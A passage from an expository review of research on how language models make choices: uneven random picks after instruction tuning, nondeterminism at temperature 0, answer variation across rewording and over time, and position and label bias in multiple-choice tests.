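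West and Potts also had the models play hide-and-seek with seven hiding places. Their opponent was a program that could read the model's probabilities and always searched the place it was most likely to choose. A player equally likely to choose each place would escape 86 per cent of the time. The 70-billion-parameter base model escaped 76 per cent of the time, and Meta's tuned version escaped 31 per cent of the time.

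One likely cause is that most of this training scores one answer at a time. Suppose answers A and B get rewards of r_A and r_B, and the model picks A with probability p. The average reward is p × r_A + (1 − p) × r_B. If r_A is even slightly larger than r_B, the average is highest when p is 1. If the rewards are equal, every value of p gives the same average, so the reward doesn't hold p at 0.7. Jang and colleagues make the same argument but didn't run the training experiment that would test it.

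Arabi and colleagues ran a version of that experiment. They generated a group of answers to the same prompt and rewarded each answer by twice the difference between its target share and its share of the other answers in the group, so answers that came up too rarely received a positive reward and those that came up too often received a negative one. After this training, the probability of heads for the 0.5 per cent coin fell from 67.8 to 4.1 per cent. That is still about eight times the target, but it shows that a reward based on shares can bring the probabilities much closer to their targets.

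These findings don't isolate a single cause. The base and tuned pairs in Jang and colleagues' study have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the base versions of their leading models. We can say with some confidence that instruction training makes the picks of small open models less even. It probably does the same to large commercial models, whose picks are also uneven.

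In *The Randomness Floor*, Hryszko (2026) makes the much stronger claim that language models can't be random at all. The study measured how far next-token probabilities were from an even spread over the whole vocabulary, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found an average of about 0.30 even for meaningless prompts. I don't think this tells us much about picking from a list. A model that picked perfectly evenly among ten digits, out of a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, would score 0.81, because it would rightly give every other token a probability of zero. The scores also vary oddly widely. Their standard deviation within a passage averaged 0.44, close to the maximum of 0.46 for 0-to-1 scores that average 0.30. Nearly every score would have to be close to 0 or 1, which suggests a fault in the recording.

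### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

GPT-4o is much more accurate at describing a distribution than at drawing from it one pick at a time. Jang and colleagues tried eight prompts that asked for one pick per call, and their average errors ranged from 0.43 to 0.52. Two other prompts asked for the whole distribution in one call, either as 20 example picks or as a set of probabilities, and both had an average error of 0.03.

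The size of this gap is a little misleading, because the prompt stated the target and a model could describe it correctly by copying it. The lists weren't really random draws either. When the researchers requested ten separate lists for each target, the items came in almost the same order every time, with heads and tails tending to alternate. When they asked for a list of one, the errors went back up to between 0.30 and 0.60.

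Single picks are hard to correct by prompting because each call is independent and has no information about the others. One of the eight prompts told GPT-4o that it had picked 3 in 94.5 per cent of earlier runs and asked it to match the target. The error for an even split among five fell only from 0.74 to 0.66. Every call received the same warning, and none could make up for what the others had picked.

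Written step-by-step reasoning adds no source of chance beyond the same lopsided token probabilities. One prompt that tested reasoning as a remedy had the model work through four steps silently and print only the result. The average error was 0.43, but this is a weak test of reasoning, since the model wrote nothing down that could affect its answer. Another prompt had the model do the decoder's job by making up a random number u between 0 and 1 and giving the option whose stretch of the line contained it. This failed because the numbers it made up weren't evenly spread. In the 70:30 test, u was always between 0.23 and 0.65. A's stretch runs from 0 to 0.7, so applying the rule correctly gave A all 200 times. With an uneven split among five options, the answer matched u in only 20 per cent of calls.

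This matters for researchers who use language models in place of survey respondents. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer opinion questions as personas, each a short description of a person's race, sex, age, education, income and party. They tested five personas on 20 questions, with 50 calls for each persona-question pair. In 57 of the 100 pairs, all 50 answers were the same, and in 80 pairs one answer came back in more than 90 per cent of the calls. Although a real person might also give the same answer 50 times, each persona stands for everybody who fits the description, and those people disagree with each other.

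The survey also tests description more fairly, because the prompt didn't contain the true distribution. Over 100 questions, the pooled answers of 100 personas were 0.46 away from real Pew Research Center survey results. When asked once for the distribution of answers, the model gave one that was 0.22 away. Choosing personas to match the people who had answered each question didn't help (0.48). The problem also wasn't limited to subjects the model knew little about. Even on the 25 questions where its descriptions were worst, they were closer to the real results than the pooled answers were (0.34 against 0.49).

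### Are the favourites just common in the training text?

A simpler explanation is that models pick 7 and 42 because those numbers are common in their training text. Gu and colleagues suggest this as a probable cause, though they didn't test it.

How often an option appears in text is a poor guide to whether a model will favour it. Lovering and colleagues counted numbers in Dolma, a public collection of three trillion tokens, and found that numbers ending in 5 are more common than numbers ending in 7. Yet none of the six models in the table above favoured a number ending in 5, and GPT-4o chose 37 when it couldn't choose 42. Frequency also can't explain why GPT-4o's answer moved from A to B when the researchers swapped the shares, or why a model's favourite word changed when Gu and colleagues listed the same five words in a different order.

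Lovering and colleagues did find some link between how common numbers are and the size of a model's errors. In problems such as "50 blue marbles and 84 red", they compared the difference in how often the two numbers appear in Dolma with how far the model's probabilities were from the correct ones. In all eight base models, a bigger difference in frequency went with a bigger error. The instruction-tuned models showed no consistent pattern, with correlations on the marble problems running from +0.57 for Llama 3.1 8B to −0.61 for GPT-4o-mini. The frequency of the colour words made little difference. These correlations concern the size of the error, not which option the model picked, so they test the explanation only indirectly.

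The training text explains the picks better if the important factor is how often a number follows a request for a random one. People who are asked for a number up to 10 often say 7, and the web contains plenty of examples. That would explain why the Llama base models pick 7 slightly more often than other numbers. But the tuned versions learned from the same text and pick 7 far more often, so the text can't explain the size of their preference. My best guess is that the training text has a good deal of influence on which option is picked most, and that instruction training largely determines how much more often it is picked. To test this properly, as Lovering and colleagues point out, researchers would have to retrain models under controlled conditions, for example on text in which they had changed how often each number appears.

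## Does the same question get the same choice again?

A model that strongly favours one option should usually repeat its choice. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a number from 1 to 10, it named 7 in 97 per cent of calls, so two of those calls would agree about 94 per cent of the time. But a user can repeat a question by sending the identical text a minute later, sending it next month, or rewording it, and a choice that stays the same in one of these cases may change in the others.

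### The identical text at temperature 0

The same text often produces different answers even at temperature 0, which removes the random draw. This happens even on a researcher's own machines. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) explains why.

Part of the cause is rounding, which can make a total depend on the order in which numbers are added. Computers store most of a model's numbers with a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it gets 1,234 and rounds it to 1,230, and adding the other 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238 and rounds it to 1,240. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

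Every logit comes out of a long series of such sums, so a different order of addition produces slightly different logits. In language models, that order doesn't depend on which of a graphics chip's many processors happens to finish first, though many engineers think it does and blame the chips for the differences. The lab ran one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got exactly the same result every time.

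A server processes requests from many users together in batches, so the same request may be grouped with different ones each time. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and the programs that do the arithmetic may divide up their sums differently for batches of different sizes. This changes the order of addition, which affects how the last digits of each logit are rounded. The decoder still picks the same token if it leads by a wide margin, but if the top two are almost level, the rounding can put the other one in front. The model then continues from a different word, and everything after it may differ too.

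To measure the effect, the lab sent one prompt 1,000 times to a large Qwen3 model at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the physicist Richard Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After the lab rewrote the arithmetic programs to add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were the same, but only whoever runs the server can make this change.

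Rounding errors are much less likely to change a one-word pick than a long response. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) gave questions to four small open models, varied the other questions in the batch, and measured how much the token probabilities changed. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 changed noticeably, but those close to 0 or 1 hardly did, as the softmax formula predicts. With two options, a small change δ in the gap between their logits changes the probability p by about p(1 − p)δ, which is 0.25δ when p is 0.5 but only 0.01δ when p is 0.99. Rounding errors of this kind would not close a gap as large as the 14.75 between GPT-4o's logits for A and B in the 70:30 test.

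Longer responses are also less likely to repeat exactly. If each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing between runs, a one-token answer comes out the same 99.9 per cent of the time, but a 1,000-token response does so only 37 per cent of the time. When a model reasons at length before it picks, its reasoning can change at any token. It can still make the same pick, because different lines of reasoning often end at the same option.

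At higher temperatures, the random draw is usually a much bigger source of variation. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked a range of open models each question from a four-option general-knowledge test ten times. They counted a model as consistent on a question if at least nine of the ten answers matched. At temperature 0.3, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B was consistent on 79 per cent of the questions and the base version on 53 per cent. At temperature 1, the figures fell to 50 and 11 per cent. Three larger instruction-tuned models were consistent on 87 to 98 per cent of the questions even at temperature 1. The tuned version of Llama may be more consistent than the base version because instruction training concentrates probability on one answer.

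### Recommendation lists

People who ask a chat service for a recommendation can't usually set the temperature, and the service may search the web before it answers. Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, measured how much such answers change. They sent 200 prompts, each suited to a list as an answer, to the public websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity between 11 and 14 July 2026. Each prompt went to each service 50 times from a German location and 50 times from an American one, for a total of 60,000 requests.

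Two answers to the same prompt put different items first 32 per cent of the time. The rate was 28 per cent for ChatGPT and 34 per cent for each of the other two. If a service put one item first in 80 per cent of its answers and a rival first in the other 20 per cent, two of its answers would also have different first items 32 per cent of the time.

The full lists changed more than the first item did. The researchers divided the number of items two lists shared by the number of distinct items across both, and got 0.60 on average, the same score as two eight-item lists with six items in common. The first item was the same all 50 times in about a quarter of the combinations of prompt, service and country, but the whole list was identical every time in only roughly 5% of them.

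The web searches explain little of this variation. When two ChatGPT answers came from the same search query and cited the same websites, their lists still differed somewhat. The time between the two requests didn't matter either, within the few days of the study. The researchers can't say how much of the variation comes from the model and how much from other parts of the service, such as experiments a company runs on some of its users.

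A single answer is weak evidence of what a service usually recommends. The number of repeats needed depends on how far the most frequent first item leads the runner-up. In seven combinations out of ten, the lead was at least 40 percentage points, and eight requests were almost always enough to identify the leader. Where the lead was 10 points or less, eight requests identified the leader only about half the time, and 25 requests about 60 per cent of the time.

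Switching services usually changed the answer more than asking again did. For a prompt about three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala first in every answer. Perplexity never listed it and named the same three other sports every time. Each service's answers were consistent on Kambala, so someone who had tried only one service would not have seen the disagreement.

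### The same question in other words

Psychologists distinguish two ways a questionnaire can be reliable. Test-retest reliability is agreement between answers when the identical question is asked again. Parallel-forms reliability is agreement between answers to different wordings of the same question. Answers can have high test-retest reliability but low parallel-forms reliability, for example if one word in the question always triggers the same reply.

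*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured both with a simple gamble. The model chose between a certain number of points and a 50 per cent chance of 20 points or nothing. The certain amount ranged from 5 to 15 points, and each model faced each of the eleven amounts 50 times. The researchers used these choices to estimate the amount at which each model switches from the gamble to the certain payment. The gamble is worth 10 points on average. A model that goes by the average gambles when the certain amount is 9 and has switched by about 10, so its estimated switching point is about 9.5.

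The researchers then changed details that shouldn't matter. In 37 versions they rearranged or reworded the prompt, for example by writing "5 in 10 times" instead of "50% chance". In 31 others they added a sentence, such as a statement that a financial adviser would review the answer. They also varied the answer format and whether the eleven amounts appeared together or in separate conversations. The table gives the results in points for four models from 2026. A lower figure means a steadier model.

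| Model | Same prompt repeated (standard deviation) | Answer format (range) | Amounts together or separate (range) | Reworded (range) | Sentence added (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.431 | 1.459 | 0.860 | 0.907 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0.185 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0.022 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Choices hardly varied for three of the models. Claude Opus 5 had the highest variation in every column, so the paper's text must be mistaken in describing it as more stable than the others.

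Opus 5's figures for rewording (0.860) and repetition (0.312) can't be compared directly, because the first is a range and the second a standard deviation. A range over dozens of results will be larger than their standard deviation even if they differ only by chance. The ranges for rewording and for added sentences cover the least variable 80 per cent of versions. If 0.312 is the noise in each estimate, the middle 80 per cent would span about 0.8 points even if wording had no effect. But chance would rarely produce a gap of 1.459 between just two versions, so whether the amounts appear together probably does affect Opus 5's choices.

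*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) provides a fairer comparison. It covers ten recent models in 23 configurations, which differ mainly in how much reasoning they request. In one part, the models rated on a numerical scale how acceptable an action was in a moral dilemma. Huang put the same dilemma in 24 forms, which differed in the scale, its direction, the wording and whether the model rated the action or its alternative. In the median configuration, chance variation between repeats accounted for 9.8 per cent of the variance between forms, and the forms themselves accounted for the rest. As a standard deviation, the effect of form was about three times that of repetition. The share due to repetition ranged from 0.7 per cent for one configuration of Claude Sonnet 5 to 27.9 per cent for one of GPT-5.6 Luna. Some forms differed in more than wording, since a scale from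 0 to 100 isn't just a paraphrase of one from 0 to 10.

The balance may differ for open-ended answers. In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin (2026) counted the brands that Gemini named in answers to five versions of a question about gifts. The published reliability score implies that the variance between repeats of the same version was about 13 times the variance between versions. This estimate is very rough because it rests on 150 answers. Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells such audits. He also had to withdraw some results in the paper's first version because they came from synthetic data.

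Newer models are mostly steadier on the gamble. Mikaelson and colleagues compared fifteen OpenAI models from five generations, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6. With a few exceptions among the small models, each generation varied less than the one before, both when the researchers repeated a prompt and when they changed how they asked for the choice. Larger models were also steadier than smaller ones. But the comparison varied only the answer format, the order of the options, the presentation of the amounts and whether the prompt asked for reasoning. It didn't include the 68 changes to the text, so it can't show whether newer models are less sensitive to wording. On moral dilemmas, Huang found that steadiness didn't consistently improve with release date or size.

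### Approve or oppose, yes or no

Huang's main experiment shows how much a model's verdict on an action can depend on how a yes-or-no question is phrased. Some models answer "no" to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?", although a model with a settled view of the action should answer "yes" to one of them.

To measure this, Huang took the rate at which a model endorsed an action when that meant answering "yes", and subtracted the rate when it meant answering "no". Scores range from −1 to 1, and a model that responds only to the action scores 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning off, scored −0.91 when "yes" came before "no" in the prompt, so it nearly always answered "no", whichever verb the question used.

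The model might be drawn to the word "no", or it might be drawn to whichever answer comes last. Huang separated these by printing the answers in both orders:

score with "yes" first = word effect + position effect

score with "no" first = word effect − position effect

The average of the two scores is the word effect, and half the difference between them is the position effect. For Sonnet 4.5, the scores were −0.91 and about −0.48, which gives a word effect of −0.70 and a position effect of −0.21, so most of the contradiction came from the word. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the word and position effects were almost equal, at −0.40 and −0.33.

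A model might also tend to affirm whatever the question proposes, approving when asked whether it approves and opposing when asked whether it opposes. Yes-or-no questions can't reveal this tendency, because affirming always means writing "yes". If a model tends to affirm but also tends to avoid the word "yes", the two effects can cancel out. Huang therefore replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, and used every combination of verb, letter and order equally often.

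OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning off, looks unbiased in the yes-or-no test, where it scored −0.08. With letters, it scored +0.42 for affirmation, meaning it gave the affirmative answer about 71 per cent of the time. A model with consistent views would do so 50 per cent of the time, because affirming one verb should mean rejecting the other.

This result also depends on wording. When Huang reworded the whole question instead of swapping the verb, Luna's score for affirmation fell from +0.42 to +0.13, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 18 dilemmas. The word effect in the yes-or-no version went from −0.03 to −0.29. So it would be a mistake to treat a score like +0.42 as a fixed trait of the model.

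Changing the verb or the order had the most effect in dilemmas where a model's own ratings were nearly balanced, and little effect where they clearly favored one side. Rounding at temperature 0 similarly changes the choice only when the top options are nearly tied.

Reasoning helped some models. It moved Sonnet 4.5's score 0.70 closer to zero, and Luna's tendency to affirm fell from +0.42 with no reasoning to +0.22 with a lot. But models don't always reason when asked to. Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to low effort, produced no reasoning in 96.5 per cent of calls.

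Huang also let the models state a decision in their own words, and had two other models sort the replies. Both found a clear decision in 97.5 per cent of the replies, and they almost never disagreed. The decisions correlated fairly well with the models' numerical ratings (median 0.87). Much of the inconsistency therefore seems to come from making the model answer with a fixed word or letter.

### The same text weeks later

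A model can give a different answer next month without having changed. If its probabilities stay at 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, two answers will match only 82 per cent of the time, whether the calls are a minute or a year apart. A change in the model would show up as a change in those probabilities, and detecting that takes many calls on each date.

Huang gave models thousands of identical prompts a second time. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer to 97.5 per cent of them after four weeks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 98.8 per cent after two weeks. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer to 85.6 per cent after three to fourteen days. But Luna's overall leaning on the dilemmas barely changed, and its agreement was no better after three days than after fourteen. This suggests that its answers differed because of ordinary random sampling rather than a change in the model.

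Claude Sonnet 4.6 did change, under an unchanged name. Anthropic's documentation states that the company doesn't alter the weights or configuration of a model once it has a name. Huang compared matched prompts from June and August 2026 and found these differences:

- With reasoning off, one measure of the effect of printed order roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091.
- A measure of the effect of swapping "approve" and "oppose" on the same prompts was −0.273 both times.
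- At the low-effort setting, the model had reasoned in 59 per cent of the June calls and did so in none of the August calls.
- The model began to refuse two dilemmas about a vet.

The first of these rests on only 11 matched groups of prompts, although two larger comparisons found drops of 41 to 48 per cent. The change in reasoning is harder to attribute to chance. Anthropic's documentation says that the software around a model, such as safety filters and the system that routes requests, can change, and it describes the effects as "minor differences". Huang's data aren't enough to tell which part changed. That hardly matters to someone who relies on a model's picks, because the picks can shift while the model's name and the user's prompt stay the same. A user who tracks only one measure could also miss the shift, since one measure stayed at −0.273.

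Daily tests suggest that results can change over much shorter periods. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) ran about 100 everyday tasks on leading models once a day from 17 to 31 August 2026. Accuracy varied enough from day to day that the top three models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5) often swapped places. With one run a day, chance alone could reorder models with similar scores, so these swaps aren't good evidence of drift. A trial run in July gives a stronger hint of drift. GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to get worse over a few days, and on 29 July OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release.

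Larger shifts have happened before. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 per cent in March 2023 to 51 per cent in June, about the same as tossing a coin.

### Repeatable and wrong

Models can repeat a wrong answer as reliably as a right one. At temperature 0.3, Mixtral 8x7B was consistent on 99 per cent of the general-knowledge questions that Pinhanez and colleagues asked. It was consistently right on 70 per cent and consistently wrong on 29 per cent, so asking it again would almost never have exposed a mistake.

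Agreement between repeated answers is better evidence that they are correct when the model's answers often vary. The base version of Llama 3 8B, at temperature 1, was consistent on only 11 per cent of the questions, but 94 per cent of those answers were correct. Mixtral's consistent answers were correct 71 per cent of the time, hardly better than its overall accuracy of 70 per cent. When a model is consistent on nearly every question, consistency can't be used to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

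On the gamble, a simple rule probably explains much of the newer models' steadiness. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that these models work out the gamble's average value and compare it with the certain payment, which gives the same result however the question is worded. The switching point was 7.57 points for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, almost exactly where a model using the average would switch. In line with this explanation, the older models came closer to the average when the prompt made the calculation easier, by showing all the amounts together or asking for reasoning first.

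The rule doesn't have to be about averages. The researchers also wrote realistic scenarios in which models tended to be cautious. In some, a low result had a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing, and small changes to the prompt moved the switching point by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a standardised scale. In others, the prompt didn't settle whether to aim high or play safe, and similar changes moved it by 0.15 to 0.24. There were only three scenarios of each kind, and the researchers tentatively suggest that a model's choices are steady when the scenario points to one obvious rule, whatever that rule is.

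A model can also follow a steady rule that ignores things that matter. GPT-5.6 Sol switched at 9.50 points whether the points were for itself, another AI system or a human. Claude Opus 5, the least steady of the four models in the table, switched at 9.10 points for itself and at 7.98 for a human, so it took fewer risks on a person's behalf. Some users would want that caution, but a test of repeatability doesn't measure it. Sol's rule also changed with the stakes. It went by the average in gambles worth about $10, but when the gamble was worth $10 million on average, it accepted a certain payment about 8 per cent below that average.

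Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the clearest case of a model giving repeatable answers that reveal little about the question. It repeated its answers most often of the three models that Huang retested after an interval. It also had the largest yes-or-no score of all 23 configurations, because it kept answering "no" both when asked whether it approved of an action and when asked whether it opposed the action.

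## How much do the order and labels of the options matter?

A model's pick can change when someone reorders or relabels the same options. *Position bias* is a tendency to pick an option because of its place in the list. *Label bias*, which some papers call token bias, is a tendency to pick an option because of its label, such as A or 1. In an ordinary list, A always comes first, so you can't tell whether a model that picks A too often favours the letter or the position.

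### Separating place from content

Suppose a researcher asks a model to choose between X and Y 200 times, listing X first in half of the trials to counterbalance the order. The model picks X in 90 of the 100 trials where X comes first and in 60 of the 100 where X comes second. X's balanced share is the average of these two rates, 75 per cent. The model picks the first option 90 times when it is X and 40 times when it is Y, which is 130 of 200 trials, or 65 per cent. So the model favours both X and the first position.

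If the researcher had always listed X first, X's share would have been 90 per cent. More trials in the same order would have made that figure more precise without correcting the error.

The balanced share can also mislead on its own, as a comparison with three simpler choosers shows:

| Chooser | X picked when first (%) | X picked when second (%) | Balanced share of X (%) | Wins for first place (%) |
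|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model above | 90 | 60 | 75 | 65 |
| Always takes X | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always takes the first option | 100 | 0 | 50 | 100 |

If X and Y are each listed first equally often, a model that always takes the first option will choose each 50 per cent of the time, even if one is excellent and the other is terrible. A 50 per cent share therefore doesn't show that the model is indifferent between them.

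### Label or place?

The distinction between label bias and position bias comes from *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), which tested 20 models on three multiple-choice exams, including MMLU, a general-knowledge exam with about 14,000 four-option questions. The 2026 RandomBench paper, whose first author is also called Zheng, is a separate study.

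The researchers first moved every correct answer to the same letter. In the original order, Llama-30B, an open model from Meta, scored 53.1 per cent and GPT-3.5 scored 67.2 per cent. With all the correct answers at A, Llama-30B scored 68.2 per cent, ahead of GPT-3.5 at 65.3 per cent. With all of them at D, Llama-30B scored 41.2 per cent.

The researchers ran two further tests to find the cause. In the first, they shuffled the letters so that any letter could appear in any position. The top option might be C and the next one A. A lean towards certain letters would then have to come from the letters themselves. In the second, they removed the letters and had the model choose the text of an option, so any remaining lean would have to come from position. They measured the lean by the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across the possible positions or letters of the correct answer. For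 GPT-3.5 on MMLU, it was 5.5 points with ordinary letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters. The researchers concluded that label bias was the main cause and that position bias was weaker and irregular.

Results were less consistent for other models. Without letters, Llama-30B and Falcon-40B still strongly favored some positions, and two Llama 2 models did so slightly more than with letters on two of the exams. Removing the letters also changes the task. For the open models, the researchers had to compare the probabilities of whole answers instead of single letters, which usually lowered accuracy.

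Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, report an odder result from Claude 3 Haiku. Its accuracy on MMLU was 67.6 per cent normally, 67.1 without labels and 64.6 with the options shuffled, but only 23.8 with both changes, which is no better than guessing. They take this as a sign that the model had relied on shortcuts, but a scoring fault seems more likely because neither change removes information about which answer is right.

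Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, repeated the shuffling test on 11 models and found it inconclusive, because the change in the lean varied so much between models. They then replaced A, B, C and D with other symbols, including rare ones such as § that have no natural order. Most of the models leaned more than before, the opposite of what we would expect if familiar letters were the problem. Shuffling the rare symbols changed the lean unpredictably, and the researchers couldn't tell how much of the lean came from the labels and how much from position.

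*Unveiling Selection Biases* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested six models and found that some were more sensitive to the order of the options than to their labels, the reverse of the original diagnosis. To test labels, the study reversed the letters and left the options in place. To test order, it reversed the list and let each option keep its letter. In both tests, it counted how often the model switched to a different option. Across six exams, PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 were more sensitive to order than to labels in 17 of 18 cases. On MMLU, for example, Gemini Pro changed 19 per cent of its answers when the letters moved and 32 per cent when the options moved.

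Two versions of the same model can have very different biases. On Winogrande, a test with two options per question, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 changed 4 per cent of its answers when only the letters swapped places and 97 per cent when the options swapped places and kept their letters, so it chose almost entirely by position. The 13-billion-parameter version changed 89 per cent and 4 per cent, so it chose almost entirely by letter. Both scored below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. An ordinary reshuffle, which swaps the options but keeps A on top, couldn't have distinguished the two models, because both changed practically every answer.

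Part of the disagreement between these studies comes from what they measured. Zheng and colleagues measured a lean over a whole exam, while Wei and colleagues counted individual answers that changed. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, prove how the two are related when every option appears equally often in every place:

overall lean = share of questions whose answer changes × unevenness of the changing answers

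The overall lean here is the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all answers, and the unevenness is the same figure for only the questions where reordering the options changes the model's answer. A model that changes its answer on 40 per cent of questions with an unevenness of 5 points has an overall lean of 2 points, as does one that changes its answer on 10 per cent of questions with an unevenness of 20 points. The lean can even be zero while order decides many answers, if some answers move up the list and others move down. GPT-3.5's small lean without letters is therefore compatible with a strong sensitivity to order.

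### The Columbia study

Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, varied both the labels and the order of the options in a task with no predetermined correct answer. They showed GPT-4 (the June 2023 version, at temperature 0) three sets of items, such as three groups of five countries, and asked which of the last two was closer to the first. They drew the sets at random, so GPT-4 should have chosen the two candidates equally often overall.

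Each trio of sets appeared in 32 prompts, one for every combination of five two-way changes: whether the labels were letters or symbols, the order of the labels, the order of the sets, whether the question said "closer" or "farther", and whether the prompt asked for an explanation or for none. Across 5,447 usable answers, GPT-4 chose the first candidate 63.2 per cent of the time. When the labels were letters, it chose B over C 74.3 per cent of the time.

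Place and label also affected each other. GPT-4 took the first candidate in 53.6 per cent of cases with letters and in 73.4 per cent with symbols. Together with the overall shares for each label, these figures imply roughly the following:

| Labels | Label the model favoured | Picked when listed first (%) | Picked when listed second (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | B | 78 | 71 |
| % and * | % | 78 | 31 |

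With letter labels, B was usually chosen wherever it appeared in the list. With symbols, the label hardly mattered and the choice depended mainly on position. This may be why rare symbols didn't remove the bias in the models that Alzahrani and colleagues tested, since weakening one cue can give another more influence.

GPT-4 did worst with the most natural prompt. When the sets appeared as A, B and C and GPT-4 had to say which was closer, it chose B 91.7 per cent of the time. Asking for an explanation lowered the first candidate's overall share from 67.9 to 58.3 per cent. A second experiment used single words instead of sets. Telling GPT-4 that the order and labels had been randomised made almost no difference, but the same statement made Llama 3.1 favour the second candidate instead of the first.

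Brucks and Toubia recommend taking the majority answer over all 32 prompts. This brought the share of choices that went to one arbitrary set to 50.01 per cent for GPT-4 and 50.06 per cent for Llama 3.1. These even splits are only limited evidence for the method, because a model that always chose the first candidate would also split evenly over a balanced set of prompts. A separate check with single words provides better evidence, since combining the prompts also made GPT-4's answers agree more often with an independent measure of similarity.

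Columbia Business School's press release, *No Matter the Question, ChatGPT wants to be First* (2025), simplified the findings by describing a bias for "Option A". GPT-4 could never choose A, because that was the label of the reference set. In the lettered prompts, it favored the label B much more strongly than the first position.

### Which place wins?

The position that a model favours varies from model to model. When Alzahrani and colleagues moved all the correct answers on MMLU to one letter, the base version of Llama 2 7B scored highest at A (66.4 per cent) and lowest at D (23.4 per cent). Its chat version scored 30.8 per cent at A and 69.4 per cent at B. The larger Llama 2 models all scored highest at C.

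The task matters too. On a school science exam, Wei and colleagues found that the chat version of Llama 2 7B chose A in 57 per cent of its answers and never chose D. The 13B version chose A in 1.4 per cent. Adding solved examples to the prompt can also change which letter a model favours. In the 2023 tests by Zheng and colleagues, Llama-30B avoided C without examples and favoured it with five.

Models also favour different letters when they write quiz questions. According to *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), Llama models tended to put the correct answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. Nearly all of them used D too rarely. Removing the letters made the models put the correct answer first more often, whereas in tests where models chose from a list, it had usually reduced their bias.

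Users who want to correct for the bias therefore need to measure which position their model favours on their task, rather than assume it is the first. Jeong and colleagues did this by repeatedly sending prompts with no meaningful content and recording which position the model chose. When they put the correct answers in the positions that Claude 3 Haiku chose least often, its accuracy fell from 67.0 to 53.3 per cent.

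### Close options and newer models

Place matters most when the options are close in merit, and the softmax formula shows why. In the example with X and Y, odds of 90 to 10 correspond to a logit gap of ln 9, or 2.20, at temperature 1. Odds of 60 to 40 correspond to a gap of 0.41. Suppose that being first adds a fixed amount to the gap and being second subtracts the same amount. Then the average of the two gaps, 1.30, comes from content, and half their difference, 0.90, comes from place. Keeping the effect of place at 0.90 and changing only the effect of content gives these results:

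| Lead of X from content (logits) | X picked when first (%) | X picked when second (%) | Wins for first place (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71 | 29 | 71 |
| 1.30 | 90 | 60 | 65 |
| 5 | 99.7 | 98.4 | 50.7 |

The bias is equally strong in all three rows, but it has almost no visible effect on the picks when X is clearly better and decides most of them when X and Y are equal.

Models are more likely to change their answer when the options are reordered if the gap between their top two options is narrow. Ok and colleagues tested this on 41 open-weight models and 12 exams. When they compared a question whose answer changed with one whose answer didn't, the question that changed had the narrower gap 85 per cent of the time in the median case. The pattern held even among questions that a model got wrong in every order, so it doesn't simply reflect which questions the model could answer.

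Newer models often show little position bias on exams. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this bias by moving the correct answers to each letter in turn and recording the difference between a model's best and worst accuracy, in percentage points. The models in this table ran with extended reasoning off, but the prompts for two columns asked for step-by-step working.

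| Model | English, direct answer | English, step by step | Chinese, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

According to the paper, larger models are less biased, answering step by step reduces the bias, and models with extended reasoning are nearly immune. The table supports this only weakly. Qwen3-235B is far larger than Qwen3-1.7B but only slightly steadier when it answers directly, and answering step by step made no difference to GPT-5.2's bias in English. GPT-5.2's 20.8 points in Chinese are also far too many to be due to chance, given over 1,400 questions per position. The evidence on extended reasoning comes only from DeepSeek models.

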